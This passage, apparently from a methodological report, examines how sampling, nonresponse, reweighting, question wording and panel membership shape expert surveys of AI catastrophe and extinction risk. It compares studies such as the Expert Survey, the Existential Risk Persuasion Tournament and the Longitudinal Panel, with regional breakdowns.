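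Third, few respondents had a special interest in the subject. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire defined as "This has been a particular interest of mine." Grace takes this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. People who work on safety are probably more likely to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But even if all of the 10.3% belonged to the concerned 40%, removing them would still leave 33% of the remaining respondents concerned.

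Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject also gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, since most had discussed the subject a few times at best. Keen respondents therefore cannot be the reason that the published median is 5%.

This leaves one kind of bias that the data cannot rule out. Some researchers may consider all speculation about the future of AI a waste of time and ignore any email on the subject. They would probably give low probabilities if they had to answer, and nobody can find them by studying the people who did reply. The only direct evidence comes from a link that Grace gave non-respondents in 2024 so they could explain their decision. Out of tens of thousands of invitees, only 12 used it, and 2 of those said they were partly trying to prevent consequences they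 expected from such research, including greater attention to long-term risks at the expense of current ones.

The evidence suggests that concerned researchers were probably at most two or three times as likely as others to reply. If so, the true share in the example is at least about a fifth. This limit on the ratio is a judgement about plausible human behaviour, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a higher one.

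A better experiment could replace some of that judgement. Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If many more people replied and the answers stayed the same, the remaining non-respondents would probably give similar answers too. The 2023 pilot allows a small version of this test, because its organizers randomly chose who got the first offer of payment. Organizers could also compare people who replied at once with those who replied only after four reminders, since the latter almost didn't reply.

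### Sampling four professions

The Longitudinal Panel's organizers wanted to hear from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. No single list covered all four groups, so they built a separate list of potential panelists for each group and enlarged it when too few people joined. This covers more kinds of expertise than a list of conference authors, but each list has its own gaps.

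The industry list depended on which companies make their employees easy to find. Murphy and colleagues wanted 550 technical staff from well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370. The business database they used had no contact details for 3 of the 10 companies with the most funding, or for 7 of the next 20.

The policy list consisted of five researchers picked at random from each of 62 think tanks or programmes, or fewer where five were not available. A researcher on a team of 10 was therefore ten times as likely to be picked as one on a team of 100. This prevents a few large institutions from dominating, but it also gives a small organization with unusual views as many invitations as a large one.

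About 11% of the people on the policy list completed at least one survey, compared with 8.5% of computer scientists, 8.5% of economists and 3.5% of industry staff. The organizers invited more people from think tanks with low response rates, including another 20 from each think tank where 10% or fewer had replied. This can add panelists from those think tanks, but the people who reply will still be the ones more willing to take part.

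Unlike most organizers, Murphy and colleagues published a detailed comparison of the people they aimed to represent with those who answered the first survey. The last column shows the respondents after reweighting.

| Characteristic | Target | Respondents | Respondents after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
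| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| In the industry group | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| Work at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Respondents were close to the target on most traits. The two large gaps were in ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and in employment at a leading AI lab. Many effective altruists regard AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems, so their share of a panel could greatly affect its risk estimates.

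The figures imply that people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees, while lab staff were about 40% as likely as everyone else. If concerned researchers had been 2.4 times as likely as others to answer the Expert Survey, they could have made up 40% of respondents but only 22% of invitees.

The figure of 2.4 may be too high, at least as a measure of who accepts an invitation. The target describes only the first set of invitees, but the respondents include people the organizers added later, some through referrals. Staff at Epoch AI, for example, could join the panel but did not count towards the target. The organizers also defined ties to effective altruism broadly, counting anyone who works on AI safety, has funding links to the movement or identifies with it. They may have found it easier to identify these ties among people who enrolled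 than among people who did not reply.

### Referrals and volunteers

A list built from citations or job titles misses people whose knowledge is hard to spot. Referrals can find them, but experts mostly know and recommend people who share their interests. If experts who are concerned about AI risk are also more willing to suggest names, the panel will include too many people they know.

Murphy and colleagues asked each expert to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should produce a wider range of opinion than an open request would. However, an expert may name an opponent who is easy to refute, or one who disagrees only on a small technical point. The people who joined by referral had an average of 11.6 years' experience, and 75% had a postgraduate degree. They were much like the other panelists in experience and education, but these figures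 don't show whether they had similar opinions.

The four lists supplied 280 of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The other 59, about one in six, probably came mostly through referrals. Nobody can say what population they represent, because their invitations depended on who their friends and opponents were.

Some panels also let people nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the people they invited to the Delphi study, of whom 163 took part. If all 163 are among the study's 272 panelists, the other 109 (40%) joined through routes for which the number of invitees is unknown.

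For the tracked invitees, the worst-case calculation gives a range 80 points wide, slightly narrower than the Expert Survey's. No range can be calculated for volunteers, because nobody knows whether the open call reached 500 qualified people or 50,000, or how many of them read it and chose not to take part. People also need to know what a study is about before they volunteer, so an open call has to state its subject, which the Expert Survey's invitation did not disclose. Someone who thinks AI risk is a fantasy has little reason to volunteer for three rounds of rating 24 types of AI risk.

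The case for accepting volunteers is strongest when organizers want arguments and specialist knowledge, and much weaker when they want to report what share of experts holds a view.

Screening can remove unqualified volunteers, but it can't correct bias in who volunteers. Organizers also seldom remove many people. Murphy and colleagues dropped only two experts for low effort, defined as taking less than 15 minutes per survey on average and writing fewer than 10 words per explanation. Grace and colleagues discarded only two answers to the extinction questions, because they were below 0% or above 100%. But according to Grace, O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys, enough to change a result if the excluded people had different views from the rest.

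### What reweighting can and cannot fix

In the basic calculation, each respondent's weight is their group's share of the target divided by its share of the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism were 28% of the Longitudinal Panel's respondents but 14% of the target, so each gets a weight of 0.14 ÷ 0.28, or 0.5. Everyone else gets 0.86 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.19. Each group's share of the weighted total then matches its share of the target.

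Matching several traits at once is harder because correcting one can undo the match on another. Murphy and colleagues used raking, a standard method in opinion polling, to adjust for experience, age, ties to effective altruism, gender, continent, education and employment at a leading lab. In raking, the analyst adjusts the weights to match each trait in turn, then repeats the cycle until all the traits are close to their targets.

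They also gave each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, having decided that the professions should count equally. This does not correct for nonresponse, since industry staff made up 36% of the invitees and policy experts only 16%.

Reweighting increases random error. With weights of 0.5 and 1.19, the average answer has about as much random error as it would from an unweighted panel 9% smaller. The problem is greater for groups that rarely reply. Matching only the target for lab staff would give each of them a weight of 2.25, and there were at most about 27 of them. If these respondents are unusual among lab staff, for instance because they are more willing to talk to outsiders, the weights magnify the resulting error.

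More importantly, reweighting corrects only for traits that the organizers know for everyone in the frame, including people who never replied, which restricts them to facts they can look up. Suppose that 20% of invitees without ties to effective altruism are concerned about AI catastrophe, and that these people are twice as likely to reply as the rest. They will make up 33% of the respondents without such ties. Reweighting multiplies the influence of every respondent without ties by 1.19, so the concerned share of that group remains 33%.

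Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting did not substantially change any of their results, even when it halved the influence of people with ties to effective altruism. This is reassuring about the traits they measured, but much of the stability follows from arithmetic. Cutting a group from 28% to 14% of a panel moves the average by only 14% of the difference between that group and everyone else. If people with ties to effective altruism expected AI to assist with 28% of working hours and others expected 18%, the average would fall by 1.4 percentage points.

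The finding also covers only the panel's first three surveys, which dealt with AI progress, the use of AI in science, and AI's adoption and social effects. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe could be more sensitive to reweighting, because the probabilities are small and one group's average may be many times another's. If people with ties to effective altruism put the risk at 20% on average and everyone else put it at 2%, the same reweighting would reduce the panel's mean by more than a third, from 7.0% to 4.5%.

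## How risk estimates differ by profession and by recruitment source

Reweighting changes the balance between groups within one panel, but estimates from different panels are much further apart. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A 2021 survey of AI safety researchers found a median of 30%, about 80 times as high, for a related but broader outcome. The gap comes partly from differences in the respondents and partly from differences in the questions.

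### The published numbers

The table combines estimates from six studies, three of which are introduced here. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival. Its organizers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to the release of their answers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed people who worked on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind and several safety organizations, including his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's staff are known for expecting advanced AI to end badly. The third study, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues questioned 111 people, most of whom work or have worked for the US government.

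| Group | Date | Number | How organizers found them | Event and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors (Grace and colleagues) | Late 2023 | 1,321 | Author lists of six AI venues | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Attendees of an invitation-only summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
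| Safety researchers (Bensinger) | 2021 | 44 | Staff of chosen organizations | The future is drastically worse because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended, no deadline | Median 30%, mean 40% |
| National security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | April–July 2026 | 111 | Professional networks and referrals | AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
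| Tournament participants (Karger and colleagues) | June–October 2022 | 169, including 32 AI experts | Forecasting records for superforecasters, outreach and applications for experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| Longitudinal Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | 339 in the first three waves | Lists for four professions, plus referrals | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

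Each row in the table describes a different event, so differences between rows can't be attributed to panel membership alone. The table leaves out the 2025 Delphi study because Saeri and colleagues collected separate ratings for each risk. It also has no row for economists, because the Longitudinal Panel's published medians combine their estimates with those of its other experts.

### Safety leaders and safety researchers

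The safety leaders' median is five times the machine learning authors' median, but the summit's organizers did not mention AI in their question, so someone worried mainly about nuclear war or engineered pandemics could also give a high answer.

Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute help to adjust for this. In June 2026, the median expert on its panel attributed about 30% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid. If the safety leaders attribute two-thirds of their 25% to AI, their estimate for AI alone is about 17%, still more than three times the machine learning authors' figure. The leaders' true share for AI is probably higher than two-thirds, since many of them chose to work on AI because they consider it the main threat. The machine learning authors were also asked about risk with no time limit, which should have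 raised their answers relative to the leaders'.

The range of answers is more informative than the medians. The lowest estimate from the 59 safety leaders was 5%, and many machine learning authors gave lower ones. The two groups therefore overlap only partly, and a slightly different question would not have made them look alike.

The summit's organizers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. Some critics objected that invitations had depended partly on agreement with a particular set of ideas, and that the organizers had recommended memos by leading proponents of those ideas before the event. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before they read the memos. The memos matter more for the survey's questions about where to spend money than for its risk estimate, because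 most attendees had held their views on risk for years.

Attendees also understood the question differently. One put the risk of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. Even panelists who largely share a worldview can therefore be answering different questions.

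In Bensinger's survey, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median estimate of 70%. The median was 26% among the 22 who named another employer and 35% among the 17 who named none. Excluding both the MIRI staff and those who named no employer lowers the mean from 40% to 28%, but the median only from 30% to 26%.

In the same year, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers from much the same community, whose median estimate was only 10%. Their question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. MIRI staff were 1 in 43 of the respondents who named an employer, compared with 5 in 27 in Bensinger's survey. This difference can't be the main reason for the gap, because Bensinger's median is still 26% without the MIRI staff.

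The answer format may have contributed to the difference. Bensinger asked respondents to write in a number, while the other team offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%, which can make low answers look normal. Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high. Whatever the cause, two surveys of overlapping groups in the same year differed threefold, so a threefold gap between two unrelated panels is weak evidence that their members disagree.

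### Four groups with one questionnaire

Comparisons between groups are cleaner when every group answers the same question. In 2012–13, Bostrom and Müller sent one questionnaire to people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Assuming that machines would eventually match humans at most jobs, respondents divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which the questionnaire defined as existential catastrophe.

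| Group | Respondents | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 18% | 2048 |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 6% | 2050 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 8% | 2050 |

The general intelligence group's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was four times the Greek association's and three times that of the most-cited authors. People who travel to a conference on general intelligence usually already believe it is possible and important, while members of a national AI association need not. The two groups with the lowest averages were also the smallest, so a few unusual answers could have shifted their averages by several percentage points.

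Bostrom and Müller's overall figure of 18% depends heavily on the relative sizes of the groups they surveyed. Of the 170 respondents, 72 came from the general intelligence conferences. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the average to 14%, and surveying only the most-cited authors would have given 8%.

The groups disagreed less about timing. Their median forecasts for the arrival of human-level machines were at most ten years apart, while their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed fourfold.

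### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the most thorough attempt to compare AI experts with skilled forecasters on the same questions. The superforecasters were people whom Good Judgment, a company Tetlock co-founded, had identified by their forecasting records. To find experts, the organizers wrote to existential risk organizations, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and social media. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and reviewers offered places to those with the most relevant backgrounds. Thirty-two of the chosen experts specialized in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run threats to humanity in general.

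The four stages separated participants' initial beliefs from what they learned from others. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before moving to teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The organizers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the median final forecasts for the period to 2100.

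| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% | 6 |

Both groups had the same definitions, deadline and payment rules, and they had months to clear up misunderstandings, so wording can explain very little of these gaps.

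The last row suggests that knowledge of AI does not fully explain the difference either. Experts of all kinds put the probability of extinction from any cause six times as high as superforecasters did, a ratio not much smaller than the one for AI extinction. Superforecasters seem to give low probabilities to unprecedented disasters of every kind, and their record on near-term questions cannot show whether they are right to do so.

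Estimates varied far more within the two groups than between their medians. The middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven participants who answered exactly zero. By choosing among the tournament's participants, an organizer could have assembled a panel with almost any median.

The biggest doubt is about who counted as an AI expert. As with the Delphi study's open call, people who already cared about the subject were the most likely to apply. In a questionnaire, 42% of all the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the previous year, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on work directly related to existential risk. A critic can therefore argue that the tournament compared people who were already worried with people who were not, and that expertise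 in AI had little to do with the result.

The machine learning authors provide a partial check on whether the tournament's recruitment inflated its AI experts' estimates, since Grace and colleagues invited them without regard to their interest in risk. If the inflation were large, the machine learning authors should have given a much lower figure. They gave 5%, slightly more than the 3% from the tournament's AI experts. Some inflation remains possible, however, because the machine learning authors answered a broader question that included disempowerment and had no deadline. A better check would separate the tournament's AI experts by their ties to effective altruism, but with only 32 of them, each group would be small.

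### Four professions in the Longitudinal Panel

The Longitudinal Panel asks computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts the same questions, so if occupation itself has a large effect on forecasts, it should be visible there. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four professions in their forecasts of AI progress. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts usually expected faster progress.

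Those results come from the panel's early waves, which did not cover catastrophe. The wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026 covered it, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Experts' median probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
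|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In its summary of these results, the institute treats the experts as one group and gives no separate medians for the four professions. Their agreement on AI progress does not show that they agree on risk. A forecast of catastrophe depends on how attackers, companies and governments respond as well as on what systems will be able to do, so two people who expect the same systems in the same year can still differ tenfold in the number of deaths they predict.

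Bostrom and Müller's groups fit that pattern, and so do two of the groups surveyed in 2026. The national security practitioners' median year for AI with human-level intelligence in all domains was 2032. The safety leaders' median was 2033, under a definition based on automating more than 90% of jobs. Yet most of the practitioners put the probability of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%, while the leaders' median for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Expected dates explain none of that difference. Much of it arises because the leaders' question also counted disempowerment and covered all causes. Among the safety leaders, the correlation between expected dates and risk estimates was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

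The June 2026 forecasts can also be compared with the tournament's, because the organizers used almost the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. The tournament's AI experts put the probability at 12% without any assumption about the speed of progress. The Longitudinal Panel's experts put it at 10% even when told to assume rapid progress, and at 2% when told to assume slow progress. Their median without either assumption would probably fall between the two.

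The most obvious explanation for the lower figure is that the two surveys drew on different kinds of experts. The Longitudinal Panel found most of its experts through lists of authors and employees, whereas the tournament relied on people who applied. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the panel's question covered only catastrophes directly caused by AI, and there were four years of news between the two surveys.

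### The same people, different disasters

Changing the event being forecast can shift an estimate more than changing the panel. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts for the probability of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050, and their median was 62%. The same panel gave a probability of 1% or 5%, depending on the scenario, that a tenth of humanity would die by that year. Raising the threshold reduced the estimate by a factor of 12 to 62.

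Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A high probability of the smaller event was therefore part of their reason for giving the larger one a low probability.

The order of the groups can reverse depending on the event they are asked about. In the tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction and catastrophe. But on the 50-death question, their median was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Describing superforecasters as sceptical is therefore misleading unless the description specifies what they are sceptical about.

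The thresholds range from 50 people to a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times as many. Others fall in between, such as the Delphi study's 1 million deaths and the national security survey's 10 million.

The national security survey shows how much depends on matters other than the death toll. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about three events:

- For AI operating outside human control within ten years, the median was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%.
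- For a catastrophe that AI causes before 2050 and that kills more than 10 million people, only 26% gave at least 10%.
- For human extinction from AI within the next 50 years, a majority gave less than 1%.

A headline writer could cite the first result to show a frightened group or the last to show a calm one. The first estimate is more than 33 times the last, even though it covers only ten years.

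Respondents may have interpreted AI "outside human control" differently. The phrase could mean that a single program escapes a test environment and is shut down the next day, or that humanity permanently loses power. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters near both ends. Different interpretations could explain this pattern, but respondents could also have imagined the same event and disagreed about how likely it was.

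"National security practitioner" is also a less clearly defined profession than it sounds. The institute recruited people through its own contacts and their suggestions. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, while 16% named intelligence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that they may have overrepresented people who consider AI an important policy issue. An ordinary intelligence analyst or infantry officer might answer quite differently. However, most of this group put the probability of extinction below 1%, so an interest in AI policy evidently does not guarantee a high estimate.

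### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

All the estimates so far came from people asked to put a number on a disaster that the organizers had described. Critics say that asking this way creates some of the concern it measures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the Expert Survey's extinction question promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and uncertain their opinions are.

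In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint archive since 2020, and received 4,260 usable responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

No single worry dominated: malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this proportion was about the same in academia and industry.

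The team also had categories for related worries, with 4.0% of answers under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI and 1.0% under disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4%, though the true total may be lower because some answers belonged to more than one category. So even on a broad definition, about one researcher in ten was most worried about something close to the subject of the extinction surveys.

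In the Expert Survey, by contrast, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. Differences in who took part probably explain little of this contrast. The London sample was broader, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, but 75% of its respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Both teams also recruited published researchers by email without regard to their views on risk.

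The two results are compatible, because a person's main worry need not be the event with the worst consequences. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% but name misinformation because they believe it is already doing damage. A question that allows only one answer also misses people's second-greatest worry, so if every researcher had ranked extinction second, the London team would still have recorded almost no concern about it.

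A sceptic can fairly reply that anyone who sincerely believes there is a 5% chance of everyone dying should worry about it more than almost anything else. If few of the people who give such a number mention extinction unprompted, they may not really believe it, and may have made up a modest-looking probability because a form required one. Prompted answers also change with the wording of the question, which supports this view. But people often worry little about dangers they admit are serious, such as nuclear war, so their day-to-day worries are a poor measure of what they believe.

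It would help to ask the same researchers both questions, with the open question first so that the other does not suggest an answer. If researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance almost never named it as their main worry, organizers would have reason to distrust the probabilities.

Support for slowing AI development cannot be converted into a risk estimate or used to check one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A person could hold that view whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, or because they worry about jobs.

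### How much membership can explain

The most useful evidence comes from studies that changed either the respondents or the question while keeping the other the same. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the Expert Survey's question with the same wording. The models' figure was twice the human researchers' median, though their answers are not independent of human opinion because the models were trained on human writing.

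| What changed | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | | | |
| AI extinction by 2100: superforecasters or AI experts | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters or AI experts | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extremely bad outcome: Greek AI association or general intelligence conferences | 6% | 24% | 4 |
| Future drastically worse: staff of other named organizations or MIRI | 26% | 70% | 2.7 |
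| Extinction or disempowerment: machine learning authors or language models | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| **Question** | | | |
| National security practitioners: extinction within 50 years or loss of control within ten | Under 1% | 33% | Over 33 |
| Longitudinal Panel experts: a tenth of humanity (rapid progress) or 50 deaths or $100 billion, both by 2050 | 5% | 62% | 12 |
| Longitudinal Panel experts: catastrophe by 2100 with slow or rapid progress | 2% | 10% | 5 |

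When the question was the same, estimates differed by a factor of two to eight depending on who was asked. The full range could be wider, because none of these studies compared the most worried group with the least worried one. Ratios also shrink as probabilities rise, because no probability can exceed 100%. In Bensinger's survey, the estimates of 26% and 70% from different organizations differ by a factor of 2.7 as probabilities but about seven as odds.

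The 80-fold gap between the tournament's superforecasters and Bensinger's respondents combines two smaller gaps. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' on the same question. The 30% from Bensinger's safety researchers was ten times the AI experts' 3%. This second gap partly reflects membership, since Bensinger chose organizations where many people worked on AI risk. It also reflects the question, which had no deadline and covered a much broader event, because the future could be drastically worse without anyone dying. No published comparison separates these effects. On a logarithmic scale, membership therefore probably explains at least half of the 80-fold gap and could explain considerably more.

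The estimates from the machine learning authors and the summit's safety leaders probably differ mainly because of who was in each group. After adjusting for other causes of extinction, the estimates still differ by more than a factor of three, and the lowest answer among the leaders equaled the authors' median. The same panel gave both the 62% estimate for a major harm event and the 2% estimate for a catastrophe under slow progress, so that difference is almost entirely due to the questions asked.

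The effect of recruitment source is better documented than that of profession. Among groups asked the same question, the largest differences are between superforecasters and experts who had volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, and between people who attended conferences on general intelligence and members of an ordinary AI association. The four professions in the Longitudinal Panel hardly differed on AI progress, and academics and industry researchers gave the same median in the Expert Survey. Replacing some computer scientists with economists might barely change a panel's estimate, at least if both came from ordinary professional lists, but recruiting the same number of computer scientists at a safety summit could make it several times higher.

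## Countries and languages missing from AI risk panels

The lists and contacts that organizers recruit from also determine which countries a panel draws on. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries for the Delphi study, but 79% of the 211 whose region they recorded were in North America or Europe. Seventeen were in Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. The other 61 panelists have no recorded region, so the whole panel's share in North America and Europe could be anywhere from 61% to 84%.

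### Where panelists live and where researchers work

Other panels have a similar skew. In *Being Human in 2035*, a collection of expert opinion from Imagining the Digital Future, nearly two-thirds of the respondents who gave a location were from North America. The table compares three such panels with two surveys of published researchers: the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, and the 2016 Expert Survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017).

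| Study | What organizers recorded | North America | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Region | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| Longitudinal Panel, first wave | Where people live | 67% | Not separate | 33%, including Europe |
| *Being Human in 2035* | Location | 64% | 24% | 13% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Country of work | 25% (US only) | 40% (EU and UK) | 35%, including 8% in China |
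| Expert Survey, 2016 | Region of first degree | 25% | 27% | 39%, including 31% in Asia (8% unknown) |

No complete list of the world's AI researchers exists, so surveys of authors give only a rough idea of where researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues received responses from people working in 92 countries, and 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. In a random sample of authors who had not replied to the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 34% had taken their first degree in Asia and 22% in North America. These figures exaggerate Asia's share of current research, because many of these authors had since moved abroad. Still, neither survey suggests that two-thirds of AI researchers are in North America.

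### Whether region changes the answers

The best-known regional difference comes from the 2016 survey. Respondents educated in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 30 years. For those educated in North America, the figure was 74 years. The gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years) was slightly wider.

The same respondents also forecast when machines would be able to take over particular jobs.

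| Milestone | Asia (years) | North America (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| All jobs | 104.2 | 168.6 | 1.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Every task | 30 | 74 | 2.5 |

The Asian group expected every milestone sooner, though the margin varied widely. Europeans did not always fall between the other two groups. They expected machines to replace AI researchers in 80 years, sooner than either.

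By 2023 the gap was smaller. Grace and colleagues found that respondents educated in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone. Forecasts had also shortened in general, and the pooled 2023 forecast was only 24 years away, so 11 years was still a large difference.

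The evidence on risk is less consistent. In 2023 the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10% among respondents educated in Asia, and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. But when asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, every regional group gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. The Asian group was also more hopeful about those effects than the North American one. It gave a median of 15% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10%, and 10% to a moderately bad one, compared with 15%.

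The doubled median on the extinction question may reflect only a slight difference between the groups. When most people answer in round numbers, a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

These figures also combine people educated in China, India, Japan and elsewhere in Asia, so they do not show how worried Chinese AI researchers are. The Delphi study cannot show this either, because only 17 of its panelists are known to be in Asia.

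### Belief, career stage, response and language

Career stage is the easiest explanation to test. Grace and colleagues compared respondents to the 2016 survey, controlling for gender, citations, years since starting a PhD and question format. People educated in North America still expected a wait about 2.9 times as long as people educated in Asia, and Europeans about 1.7 times as long. Neither seniority nor citations had a significant effect in 2016 or 2023.

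Nonresponse is also unlikely to explain the 2016 gap. People educated in Asia made up 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, a difference that chance could easily produce. The people who replied could still have been atypical of their region, but to create the whole gap, optimists about AI progress would have had to be more likely to reply in one region and doubters more likely to reply in the other.

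Language is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap between the groups' forecasts. The respondents had all published at English-language conferences, and many of those from Asia were studying or working elsewhere, but they could still have understood an abstract definition differently. If so, the groups should agree about familiar jobs and disagree about "every task". They agreed about truck drivers, but their forecasts for shop work, which is just as familiar, differed by a factor of two. This suggests that misunderstanding probably did not create the gap, though it may have widened it.

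The most likely explanation for much of the gap in timelines is therefore a real difference in beliefs. There is much less reason to infer a difference in beliefs about risk, because the regions differed clearly on only one of the two questions.

Even the result on timelines does not show what would happen if a panel recruited more people who live in Asia. A researcher who earned a first degree in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian in the Expert Survey but as North American in the Longitudinal Panel. Researchers who left Asia may think differently from those who still live there.

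### How researchers get left out

Most of the imbalance in the Longitudinal Panel existed before anyone replied, because 60% of the people Murphy and colleagues set out to represent lived in North America. Their sources for economists included a standing panel of US economic experts. Of the 119 policy experts who took part, 75 worked at 17 organizations, nearly all American. About a quarter of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, all American or American-owned.

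Lists of authors reach more countries but leave out people who publish only in languages other than English. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire was only in English and that the authors they invited had published in English. About 286 of their respondents were in 45 low- and middle-income countries other than China and India, an average of six or so per country.

Visas can affect who joins even an online panel. Saeri and colleagues built their database of experts partly from lists of conference attendees. A researcher who could not get a visa for those conferences would be missing from those lists and would have had fewer chances to meet people who might refer them.

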